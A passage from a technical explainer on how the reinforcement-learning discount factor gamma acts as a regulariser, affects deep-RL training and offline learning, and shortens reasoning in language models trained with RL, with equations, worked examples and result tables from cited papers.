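With neural networks, neither a lower γ nor an L2 penalty was consistently better. Amit and colleagues trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and scored the final policies by undiscounted total reward. A γ of around 0.99 was best at 200,000 steps, and the best γ was generally lower with fewer steps, as in their example of a four-legged robot called Ant with γ at 0.8. An L2 penalty with γ at 0.999 helped less than a lower γ on some tasks and more on others, especially when data were scarcest. The result at 200,000 steps supports the usual setting of 0.99 for these robots and gives no reason to go lower.

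### Mixing every action with the same guess

The second equivalence is for agents that plan with an estimated model. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a planner that keeps γ_eval but changes the model. For every state and action, it gives a weight of 1 − ε to the estimated probabilities and a weight of ε to a uniform distribution over all states. The Bellman equation for the best value of taking action a in state s becomes

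Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ_eval(1 − ε) × (expected value of the next state in the estimated model) + γ_eval ε × (average value of all states)

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it acts like a constant added to every reward, which doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing task. Without it, the equation is the Bellman equation of the original estimated model with discount factor γ_eval(1 − ε). Planning with a lower γ therefore gives the same policy as planning at γ_eval with ε = 1 − γ/γ_eval.

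In the workshop example, an owner with a γ_eval of 0.8 plans with a γ of 0.5 and never repairs the machine. The equivalent ε is 0.375. In the mixed model, a repair produces a good machine only 81% of the time, and a worn machine that keeps running has a 19% chance of being good again next Monday, so repairs look less useful than they are. Running the worn machine is worth 27.2 in this model and repairing it is worth 26, compared with 8 and 6.8 in the original model at a γ of 0.5. Running is worth 1.2 more than repairing in both models.

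Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* that any distribution, uniform or not, gives the same policy, as long as it is the same for every state and action. A follow-up, *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024), gives a version for agents without a model, in which averaging every action's value with the same constant, whatever its value, leads to the same policy as a lower γ. The effect on the policy therefore comes from the values moving closer together, and is the same whether they shrink towards zero or another number.

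### A prior that grows with the data

In statistics, a prior represents what someone assumes before seeing the data. A simple prior for transition probabilities consists of pseudo-counts, which are imaginary observations added to the real ones. If a planner has seen a state-action pair n times and adds m pseudo-counts spread evenly over all states, the prior's share of the resulting estimate is m/(n + m). Setting this share equal to ε gives the prior that a lower γ implies:

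m = n × (γ_eval − γ)/γ

Moving from 0.99 to 0.9 makes m one tenth of n. The table compares this with an ordinary prior of 10 pseudo-counts:

| | Pair seen 1,000 times | Pair seen 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts implied by lowering gamma | 100 | 1 |
| Prior's share of the estimate | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Pseudo-counts in a fixed prior | 10 | 10 |
| Prior's share of the estimate | 1.0% | 50% |

A sensible prior has less influence as data accumulate. If the true probability of a transition is one half, an estimate from 1,000 observations has a typical error of 0.016, while one from 10 observations has a typical error of 0.16, so the prior should have much more weight in the second estimate. A fixed prior works this way, because accumulating data outweigh it. The prior implied by a lower γ instead grows along with the data, so it would still make up 9.1% of the estimate after a million observations.

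The used machines from the previous section show how this can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the owner now has records of two makes. They cover 1,000 machines of the first make, of which 600 were sound, and only two of the second, both of which were sound. The second make therefore looks better at every γ above zero.

Lowering γ only makes the owner more reluctant to swap, and it rules out the wrong make first. Swapping looks worthwhile only if the estimated chance of a sound machine is above 1/(2γ), so the first make looks better than the old machine only when γ is above 0.83, and the second when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.8, the owner therefore rejects the well-documented make and buys the one with two records. A fixed prior of 10 pseudo-counts, split equally between sound and faulty, would lower the second make's estimate from 100% to 58% and leave the first at 60%, putting the first narrowly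 ahead.

### Where the harm appeared in experiments

Rathnam and colleagues first looked for this harm in 2021, in three small grid problems. They made the data uneven by collecting it with better policies or by restricting where trajectories started, but the results were inconclusive. One of the problems has a small reward at one end of a line and a larger one at the other. In that problem, no form of regularisation helped once most of the data came from the optimal policy.

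In a more direct comparison in 2023, Rathnam and colleagues estimated transition probabilities from random data, assumed that the rewards were known, and planned with either a lower γ or a fixed uniform prior. When every state-action pair was observed equally often, the two methods had identical losses, as the theorem predicts. When the starting states and actions were random, so that the counts were mildly uneven, the fixed prior did better over a range of strengths in all three test problems. In two of these, the plotted losses varied only slightly, from about 2.4 to 2.7 in the random ten-state MDPs of Jiang and colleagues, where a lower γ is known to help, and from about 5.7 to 6.0 in a nine-state problem made of two loops.

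Losses were larger in the third problem, River Swim, ranging from about 10 to 30. Its six states lie in a row, with a small reward at the left end and a larger one at the right. Swimming left always works, but swimming right is against the current and often fails. A planner that mixes both actions with the same distribution underestimates how much the choice of direction matters.

River Swim also has a problem that evenly distributed data would not solve, because the two actions have different effects. Rathnam and colleagues replaced the uniform prior with one in which the first action always moves the agent left and the second always moves it right, which reduced the loss further. This is unsurprising, since the prior contains much of what the planner needs to know. But an engineer often knows roughly what each action does, and lowering γ provides no way to use that knowledge.

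### Setting the strength for each state and action

The remedy that Rathnam and colleagues propose keeps the uniform distribution but chooses a separate ε for each state-action pair. Let T be the true probability of moving to a particular next state, N the number of states and n the number of observations of the pair. The expected squared error of the mixed estimate, added up over all next states, is

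(1 − ε)² × Σ T(1 − T)/n + ε² × Σ (1/N − T)²

The first part comes from sampling noise, which shrinks as ε grows. The second comes from pulling the estimate towards a distribution that may be wrong. The sum is smallest when

ε = K/(K + n), where K = Σ T(1 − T)/Σ (1/N − T)²

This has the same form as the prior's share m/(n + m), so K is a number of pseudo-counts that does not grow with the data. Suppose there are ten states and an action leads to five of them with equal probability. Then K is 8, and the uniform distribution gets a weight of 44% after 10 observations and 0.8% after 1,000. If an action always leads to the same state, K is 0 and the method does not change the estimate.

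Calculating K requires the true probabilities, which the planner doesn't have. Substituting the observed frequencies can fail when data are very scarce, because a pair seen only once appears to lead to one state with certainty. K is then 0, so the method applies no regularisation where it is most needed. For the main model-based experiments in their 2024 paper, Rathnam and colleagues instead drew many sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data, and chose the ε that worked best across them.

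In the tabular tests, the remedy had a lower loss than a reduced γ and came close to or beat the best fixed prior, without any tuning. It also did well in a simulator of chemotherapy for a type of brain tumour, where the planner decides each month whether to give the drug and the model's structure came from data on 21 patients. But in that simulator a lower γ and a fixed uniform prior performed about equally well, and the 2024 paper found the same in random grids adapted from those of Amit and colleagues. So uneven data does noticeable harm in only some problems.

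A designer can't get the same result by giving each state-action pair its own γ, because the second equivalence needs the extra term in the Bellman equation to be the same everywhere, and that term varies when ε does. *AdaGamma* (2026) studies state-dependent discounting, which is a different method.

The remedy also failed without a model. Rathnam and colleagues tried choosing the ε for each pair that minimised the error in its estimated value, and the agents did worse than with a single ε for all pairs. If every estimate is too high, the error is smallest when the above-average estimates are pulled all the way down to the average and the others are left unchanged. The values become more accurate, but the best actions now look equally good, so the agent can't choose between them.

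### Pessimism in offline learning

In offline learning, an agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try an action to check its estimate. The actions it overestimates, and therefore picks, are often rare in the data. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pessimistic algorithms counter this by subtracting a penalty from each estimate in proportion to the uncertainty about that state and action. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that such pessimism is often necessary when the data cover only some state-action pairs. It names conservative Q-learning, which keeps value estimates low during training, as one of the best-performing methods.

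Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that lowering γ is itself a form of pessimism. Imagine a planner that suspects that at each step, with probability ε, something will move the agent to another state, and that assumes this will be the worst state for its policy. Let W(s) be a policy's value at the lower discount factor, (1 − ε)γ_eval. Its worst-case value at γ_eval is then

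W(s) + (γ_eval × ε/(1 − γ_eval)) × (the lowest W of any state)

The optimal policy at the lower discount factor has the highest W in every state, so it maximises both terms. Planning at 0.95 instead of 0.99 is therefore equivalent to preparing for a 4% chance per step of landing in the worst state.

The word "pessimism" overstates this effect, however. If the planner assumed that the agent would land in the best state, the formula would contain the highest W instead of the lowest, and the same policy would still be optimal. The imagined accident is also equally likely after every action, so it doesn't favour well-covered actions over poorly covered ones. The owner choosing between two makes of machine would still pick the one with two records. Hu and colleagues call the mechanism "coarse" because one parameter affects all state-action pairs.

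A lower γ can still limit the damage from poorly covered actions, because errors accumulate less. An overestimate of b at every later step adds up to 99b when γ is 0.99 and 19b when it is 0.95.

### Bounds and results for offline learning

Hu and colleagues prove two limits on the loss. The first is for an algorithm that already subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. With high probability, its loss is at most

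(2c × r_max/(1 − γ)²) × √(C × d³ × ζ/N) + r_max × (1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ))

Here r_max is the largest reward, N is now the number of recorded transitions, d is the number of features that describe a state and action, ζ is a logarithmic factor and c is an unspecified constant. The second term is the discount term from Jiang and colleagues' bound. The coverage coefficient C is new. In the tabular case, it is the largest ratio of how often the best policy uses a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 100.

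Poor coverage has the same effect on the bound as a small data set, because multiplying C by four cancels the benefit of four times as much data. Both increase the first term, which lowers the γ that minimises the bound.

The other limit on the loss applies to an algorithm whose only pessimism is a lower γ. If γ is below γ_eval by a fraction proportional to √(d × ζ/N), the loss is at most a constant times r_max/(1 − γ_eval)² × √(C × d² × ζ/N). Here ζ differs slightly from the earlier ζ, and C is similar to the earlier coefficient. The result requires a large data set, because otherwise the prescribed γ would be negative. As the data set grows, the prescribed γ rises towards γ_eval.

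The experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline data sets in which scores run roughly from 0 to 100. Hu and colleagues took 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy and added up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table gives the scores of TD3+BC, an offline method that keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, averaged over three runs:

| Simulated robot | Noisy trajectories | Gamma 0.99 | Gamma 0.95 |
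|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker2d | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Halfcheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Halfcheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The lower γ prevented a collapse on two of the robots when the data were noisy, but with clean data it lowered Walker2d's score by about ten points. Halfcheetah's scores hardly changed. Another method, COMBO, adds artificial data from a learned model. Even without noisy trajectories, a lower γ raised its score from 26.1 to 65.5 on Walker2d but lowered it from 32.6 to 27.6 on Halfcheetah.

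To test a lower γ as the main source of pessimism, Hu and colleagues used SAC, an algorithm designed for agents that can collect new data. When the agents trained on expert recordings of a robot hand, lowering γ raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1 for twirling a pen and from 2.2 to 106.4 for opening a door, but only from 0.4 to 0.5 for moving a ball. Each agent also had some protection from an ensemble of 50 value networks, a technique the paper lists among existing conservative methods. Hu and colleagues conclude that a lower γ alone does not match the best offline algorithms.

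The best γ was higher with larger data sets, and also when TD3+BC kept its policy closer to the recorded actions. On maze tasks with a single reward at the end, a γ of 0.98 scored 45.7 in the largest maze, compared with 37.8 for 0.99, but 0.99 scored slightly higher in the smallest maze. All these scores come from running the finished policies in a simulator, which an engineer who has only the recorded data can't do. On Walker2d, the wrong choice between 0.95 and 0.99 lowers the score by about 10 points if the data are clean and about 45 if they are noisy.

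## How does the discount factor affect training with neural networks, and how is it chosen?

A γ close to 1 can make training harder, even when an agent can collect new data throughout. A neural network usually learns from targets that depend partly on its own estimates, and as γ rises, these targets get larger, noisier and more sensitive to the network's errors. A low γ avoids much of this but can discount distant rewards so heavily that the network can't learn from them.

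### Why training gets harder near 1

Suppose every reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent from step to step. The variance of the return is then 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − γ²). This is about 5 when γ is 0.9, 50 when it is 0.99 and 500 when it is 0.999.

Suppose one action earns 1 more than another immediately and makes no difference later. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, an agent that compares average returns must try each action about 42 times at a γ of 0.9, 402 times at 0.99 and 4,002 times at 0.999. The extra trials only average out noise in rewards that the choice doesn't affect. This noise can grow even faster as γ rises if rewards are correlated, for instance if a robot that falls early loses all its later rewards.

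Temporal-difference methods reduce this noise by using the estimated value of the next state instead of waiting for the full return. But any error in that estimate enters the target, and these errors accumulate over more steps when γ is high. Q-learning is especially prone to overestimating values because it uses the highest estimate in the next state.

With function approximation, an update can also raise its own target. Suppose a formula with a single parameter w values one state at w and the next at 2w. Neither the step between them nor the step that ends the episode earns a reward, so the correct w is 0. An update in the first state changes w in proportion to 2γw − w, which moves w away from 0 whenever γ is above 0.5. Updates in the second state move w back toward 0. With γ at 0.99, w still grows without limit if the algorithm updates the first state more than about four times as often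 as the second. With γ at 0.6, w grows without limit only if the algorithm updates the first state more than 20 times as often.

A high γ also makes the differences between actions smaller relative to the values themselves, which is the problem that reward centering reduces.

François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw these problems in a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to play Atari video games by Q-learning. DQN has some protection against them because it learns from a random selection of past experience and computes targets with an older copy of the network that changes only occasionally. Yet when the researchers let γ keep rising beyond 0.99 in the games Q*bert and Seaquest, the scores fell badly and the network severely overestimated its values.

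### Using gamma to reduce noise in policy gradients

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aim to maximise the undiscounted total reward of an episode and use γ only to reduce noise in the policy gradient.

Their method makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is the amount by which the action's value exceeds the policy's average value in that state. Let χ(l) be the effect of the action on the expected reward l steps later. The discounted advantage is then

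χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + …

If the effects of an action fade well within 1/(1 − γ) steps, discounting removes noise from later rewards and loses very little. But if an action raises the reward by 10 after 200 steps, a γ of 0.99 reduces that effect to 1.3, and more data will not correct the error.

The method has another parameter, λ, which is also between 0 and 1. It estimates the advantage from the temporal-difference errors δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where V is a learned value function:

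estimated advantage = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

When λ is 1, the intermediate values cancel and the estimate is the discounted return minus V(s_t). This estimate is noisy but does not rely on V being accurate. When λ is 0, only δ_t remains, which is much less noisy but relies heavily on V being accurate.

Lowering λ is safer than lowering γ if V is accurate, because lowering γ causes an error even if V is exact. In the example with the delayed reward, an accurate V(s_{t+1}) already includes the 1.3, so the later terms average to zero and λ can shrink them without causing an error.

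Intermediate values of both parameters worked best in the experiments. For balancing a pole on a cart, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the best γ was between 0.96 and 0.99. For a simulated two-legged robot, it was between 0.99 and 0.995. The robot acted 100 times a second, so these values gave an effective horizon of one to two seconds, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. Schulman and colleagues compared the pole-balancing policies after 20 rounds of training, which favours settings that learn quickly, so a higher γ might do better with more training.

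### Do low discount factors fail because actions look alike?

A low γ often works badly with function approximation when rewards are rare. The usual explanation is that it makes the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, too small. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) tested this explanation on a row of 50 states with an exit at each end. The only rewards were at the exits, and going left was always best, whatever the value of γ.

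One experiment used a linear formula for values in which neighbouring states shared parameters. The formula could represent the correct values exactly, and the algorithm updated every state and action in turn, so neither limited data nor poor exploration could explain a failure. The algorithm learned the right policy at every γ when it stored values in a table, but with shared parameters its performance collapsed below a certain γ. This threshold was higher when more states shared each parameter.

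Experiments by van Seijen and colleagues suggest that small gaps are not the cause. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 made every gap 100 times larger, but the results hardly changed. To test whether the gaps' size relative to the values was the problem, they added rewards that raised every action's value by 100. This made the relative gaps much smaller, but also made no significant difference.

The test with larger rewards is less informative about neural networks, which can be sensitive to the size of rewards. If a linear formula starts with all its parameters at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 multiplies every estimate by 100 throughout training, so the ranking of actions cannot change.

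Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the real problem is how much the gaps differ between states. In a simplified version of the row, moves always succeed and only the left exit gives a reward, of 1. An agent k steps from that exit gets a discounted reward of γ^(k−1) by going left. If it first steps right, it arrives two steps later and gets γ^(k+1).

| Gamma | Gap 1 step from the exit | Gap 49 steps from the exit | Ratio |
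|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.000008 | about 45,000 |

Training usually minimises the average squared error, regardless of how much accuracy each state needs. At a γ of 0.8, an error of 0.001 is harmless next to the exit but can easily reverse the choice of action in the state farthest from it. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 does not change the ratio between the gaps in action values at these two states.

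Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of each value. The logarithms of γ^(k−1) and γ^(k+1) always differ by 2 × ln(1/γ), or 0.45 at a γ of 0.8, however far away the exit is. The actual mapping is

f(x) = c × ln(x + γ^K) + d

where c and d set the scale and starting point. The term γ^K keeps the logarithm finite when a value is zero, and K sets roughly how many steps away a reward of 1 can be and still make a noticeable difference.

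Random returns complicate this, because the average of their logarithms is lower than the logarithm of their average. If a return is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1, its mean is 0.55, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.32. The algorithm therefore does part of its averaging on the ordinary scale. It also learns positive and negative rewards separately, since a negative number has no logarithm. In the 50-state row, this version learned the right policy even at low γ, which supports the explanation based on uneven gaps.

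The evidence from Atari games is weaker. Van Seijen and colleagues tuned γ on six games and found that 0.99 was best for DQN and 0.96 for their logarithmic version. They report strong results for the logarithmic version on 55 games, but doubt that a better-suited objective is the only reason. Much lower values of γ did not work as well, possibly because the team kept other settings designed for the original DQN.

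### Raising gamma during training

A designer can start with a low γ while the network's estimates are poor and raise it as they improve. François-Lavet and colleagues did this with DQN by reducing 1 − γ by 2% after every 250,000 steps. γ reached 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a starting value of about 0.95. The effective horizon therefore grew from about 20 steps to 100. The table compares scores with those of agents that used a γ of 0.99 throughout:

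| Game | Fixed, 20 million steps | Rising, 20 million steps | Fixed, 50 million steps | Rising, 50 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 |

On Q*bert, the rising γ gave a 64% higher score after 20 million steps but only an 8% higher score after 50 million, so most of the benefit was faster learning. The Seaquest average after 20 million steps combines five runs with very different scores. Two scored over 11,000, while the other three scored about 2,600, less than any run with a fixed γ. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low γ can reduce exploration and leave the agent stuck with a mediocre strategy.

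Scores were higher in all the games when the learning rate also started larger and fell as γ rose, reaching 16,124 on Seaquest. The paper doesn't report results for the same learning rates with a fixed γ, so it's unclear how much the rising γ contributed to the higher scores.

Some schedules start γ at zero, so the network first learns only from immediate rewards. In *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022), γ for a robot's network rose from zero to its final value over the first 10,000 iterations, to keep the network's random initial value estimates out of its early targets.

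OpenAI Five, the system that defeated the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, used much longer horizons. In its 2018 announcement, OpenAI described raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives γ as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. This is an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes of a game that typically lasts 45. This horizon gives more weight to destroying towers and winning than to quick gains.

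According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the system trained on pieces of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, rather than the full 14 minutes, and used learned values to estimate the rewards that came later. It used the same advantage estimate as Schulman and colleagues, with λ at 0.95. Each round of training could use nearly three million steps of play, which probably helped to average out the noise from such a high γ. But the team set many details without testing them separately, so the victory does not show that the schedule was necessary.

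### Learning gamma, or choosing among several values

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) describes an algorithm that adjusts γ automatically during training. The algorithm updates the network on one batch of experience with the current γ, then evaluates the updated network on a new batch with a fixed reference γ. It calculates how the current γ affected this evaluation and moves γ in the direction that would have improved the result.

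The reference γ has to stay fixed for this to work. If all rewards are positive, an algorithm that scored each γ by its own discounted return could improve the score by raising γ without improving the policy. The designer still has to choose the reference value, and so has to decide what the agent should achieve.

A network trained for one γ may give poor estimates when γ changes, so Xu and colleagues also gave the network the current γ as an input. In a small test, steps with a reward of 0.1 alternated with steps whose rewards were pure noise. The algorithm learned a high γ for the informative steps and a low γ for the noisy ones. With a single γ for all states, it achieved the best published performance at the time on 57 Atari games. In preliminary tests, letting γ vary between states gave no significant benefit.

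DeepMind's Agent57 (2020), another Atari system, instead trained a family of policies with different discount factors and chose among them during training.

Samiei and colleagues combine several discount factors. In their foraging experiments, the best horizon was 16 to 32 steps, and higher values of γ worked better when there were fewer rewards to collect. In other grid tasks, any horizon from 32 to 512 steps worked well when the agent had to reach a single large reward. A horizon of 128 steps was best in a four-room task with a large reward that disappeared after a time limit.

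Their adaptive agent learns separate values for each discount factor γ and acts on a weighted average of them. A small network sets the weights according to the state, and it learns from errors measured without discounting. The agent faced three tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each, and its total reward stayed close to that of an agent using the best single γ. In the four-room task, every run collected the large reward of 36 but collected the remaining 4 points less reliably. At least five of the ten runs gave most weight to discount factors that did poorly on their own.

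These experiments used tables of values, so they do not show how the method would work with large neural networks. Samiei and colleagues also helped the agent by resetting its exploration at every change of task and choosing a suitable initial learning rate for each task.

### Recent evidence on values above 0.99

Recent work still often starts from a fixed γ of 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) used it as the default before testing other values. Its agents controlled a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly changing and recombining candidate solutions. At each step, the agent chose how many candidates to generate, with the aim of finding a hidden string of n bits in as few evaluations as possible.

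They trained two kinds of agent. DDQN is a version of DQN that reduces overestimation by using one network to choose the best next action and another to value it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The table gives the average number of evaluations divided by n, for strings of 200 bits, so lower is better:

| Gamma | DDQN, original reward | DDQN, reward divided by n | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, reward divided by n |
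|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.72 | 7.49 | 7.12 | 7.55 |
| 0.99 | 7.05 | 6.82 | 5.72 | 7.41 |
| 0.995 | 6.72 | 6.32 | 5.81 | 7.17 |
| 0.9998 | 5.88 | 5.76 | 5.90 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 5.71 | 5.90 | 6.86 |

For comparison, a policy derived from theory needs 6.24 and a near-optimal one needs 5.61.

With the original or scaled reward, DDQN mostly improved as γ rose to 1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the length of the task. Even with strings of 100 bits, a good policy takes about 150 steps, more than the effective horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

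With the shifted reward, setting γ above 0.99 made the results worse. The shift subtracts an amount from every reward to encourage exploration. This lowers the true values, so actions the agent has rarely tried look better than those it has learned about. The higher γ is, the further the values fall. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that very large shifts destabilise training, but the gradients they measured were about equally large at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1.

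The shift may also have changed the goal. Because these episodes end, lowering the rewards favours shorter episodes, especially when γ is high. An agent with γ = 1 would then try to reduce the number of steps as well as the number of evaluations, although only evaluations count in the final score.

PPO did not improve consistently. With the original reward, changing γ made little difference. With the scaled reward and strings of 300 bits, PPO did best when γ was 0.995 and worse at 1 than at 0.99. For strings of 100 bits, the variance of the return stayed at about 20 when γ was 0.99 but grew rapidly with episode length when γ was 1. Lowering λ did not solve the problem. An automated search over seven settings, including γ, took about a week and gave a γ of 0.986. The settings it found made training more stable, but the policies for strings of 100 bits or more were no better than with the default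 settings.

The scores in the table are for the best policy found during each set of runs, so they don't show some of the instability in training. DDQN's training remained fairly unstable with γ at 1, while training with the shifted reward and γ at 0.99 usually found good policies sooner and kept them.

### A procedure for choosing gamma

Van Seijen and colleagues distinguish between the metric an agent learns from and the metric used to evaluate it. They evaluated agents on three small tasks by undiscounted reward over 12 steps. A high γ worked best in the task where a small early loss led to a large gain. A low γ worked best where an agent with a high γ would head for a large, distant reward and have no time left for a smaller one. An intermediate γ worked best where wind could blow the agent into a penalty.

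Returns calculated with different values of γ are on different scales, so they can't be used to compare those values. A designer should therefore choose one evaluation criterion before tuning γ and use it for every candidate. The criterion could be the total reward per episode, the average reward per step, or a discounted return if the task has a real interest rate or chance of stopping.

The designer next chooses candidate discount factors by their effective horizon, starting from how long actions take to affect rewards. If episodes last 1,000 steps, reasonable candidates are 0.98, 0.99, 0.995, 0.9975 and 0.99875, whose horizons double from 50 to 800 steps, together with 1. If the best candidate is at either end of the range, the designer should extend it where possible.

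Each candidate γ needs the same amount of training and several runs with different random seeds. If there is enough compute, the designer should also retune the learning rate and the size of the rewards for each γ, because settings that suit 0.99 may not suit 0.999. The designer then ranks the trained policies by the evaluation criterion. The highest of several noisy scores is often partly due to luck, so the designer should retrain with the winning γ and new seeds before relying on its score.

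If a high γ does badly, it helps to compare the network's predicted values with the returns its policy actually collects, using the same γ for both. Predictions that are far too high suggest errors are building up in the targets, which a lower learning rate or a method such as DDQN may fix without shortening the horizon. If the predictions are about right on average but results vary widely between runs, noise is more likely the cause, and larger batches or a lower λ may help. If these changes don't work, the designer can lower the planning γ and judge the new policy by the original criterion.

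## What does discounting do to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Most reinforcement learning for language models sets γ to 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward however long it is. With γ below 1, each extra token lowers that reward. Training can then shorten answers by removing unnecessary reasoning, but it can also shorten them in ways that reduce accuracy.

### Why gamma is usually 1

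A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually model this process as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the new token. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. In tasks with checkable answers, a program then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and all earlier rewards are usually zero.

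Every episode ends, so γ can be 1, and the expected return is then the probability of a correct answer. Values of γ that suit simulated robots would almost eliminate the reward. At 0.99, the reward for a correct answer 1,000 tokens away is multiplied by about 0.00004.

Current code and papers confirm that γ = 1 is the default. *Config Explanation*, in the documentation for the widely used training library verl, lists a default of 1.0 for both γ and λ. Schulman and colleagues introduced λ for estimating advantages. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) describes γ = 1 as common practice. *TPPO* (October 2026) sets both parameters to 1 in its PPO baseline, with limits of 8,192 tokens for mathematics and 20,000 for scientific coding. Yang and colleagues consider lowering γ a largely unexplored way to control length.

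### Accuracy against length

Suppose a model can give either a 200-token answer that is right half the time or a 1,000-token answer that is always right. If the discounted reward for a correct answer of K tokens is γ^K, the two options have these values:

| Gamma per token | 200 tokens, right half the time | 1,000 tokens, always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
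| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The switching point is a γ of about 0.9991, where γ^800 equals 0.5. At a γ of 0.9999, another 100 tokens of reasoning are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 1% of its current level.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a γ close enough to 1 shortens answers without sacrificing accuracy. Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly, L the average length of its correct answers and H the length limit. The policy's expected discounted reward is

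p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)) + remainder

where the remainder is at most (1 − γ)² × (H − 1)(H − 2)/2. As γ approaches 1, any difference in p outweighs the other terms. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L has the higher value. A Blackwell-optimal policy, which is optimal for every γ close enough to 1, therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

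The proof assumes a fixed length limit, a reward of exactly 0 or 1 that arrives only at the end, and a finite set of policies. The last assumption guarantees a final switching point below 1, as in a finite MDP.

A neural network can change its probabilities continuously, so it can represent infinitely many policies. Suppose a setting x between 0 and 1 shortens every answer to 1,000 − 800x tokens but lowers accuracy to 1 − x². For γ near 1, the best x is about 400 × (1 − γ), so the accuracy loss shrinks toward zero as γ approaches 1 but remains above zero for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9999, the best x is about 0.04, which shortens answers by 32 tokens and lowers accuracy by 0.16 percentage points.

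Ayoub and colleagues address this by having the trained model choose its most likely token at every step. With a finite vocabulary and a length limit, only finitely many such policies exist. But training adjusts a policy that samples tokens at random, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best deterministic policy. Ayoub and colleagues also adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula to give a γ that is always high enough. The formula depends on the number of states, and every possible text up to the length limit counts as a state, so it can't be used to choose γ in practice.

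The theorem concerns only the length of correct answers. A wrong answer earns 0 whether it takes 500 tokens or 3,000, so discounting gives no direct incentive to abandon a hopeless attempt early. Ayoub and colleagues describe a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but a penalty that applies to every answer also lowers the reward for long wrong answers. Suppose two policies are each right half the time. One uses 500 tokens when right and 3,000 when wrong, while the other uses 510 when right and 500 when wrong. The first policy has the higher expected return under discounting, but the second does under the per-token penalty.

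### How Ayoub and colleagues applied the discount

Their reward for an answer with K reasoning tokens is

γ^K × correctness reward + formatting reward

The model writes its reasoning between tags, and only the tokens between them count towards K. When the discount covered the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. The formatting reward has no discount, so the model keeps its full incentive to use the tags.

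Discounting can also make a model stop reasoning altogether if its policy changes too fast. To prevent this, Ayoub and colleagues penalised the policy for differing from a reference model, a recent copy of itself. They replaced the copy at regular intervals, so the model could change a lot over training but only a little at a time. Shorter answers also provide fewer tokens to learn from, so the researchers generated more answers for the discounted models where the comparison would otherwise have been unfair.

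They looked for the lowest γ that preserved accuracy on the training problems. For each model and data set, they considered the discounted runs whose training accuracy was at least as high as the undiscounted run's, and reported the one with the shortest answers, without using test scores to choose it.

| Test set and model | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
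|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
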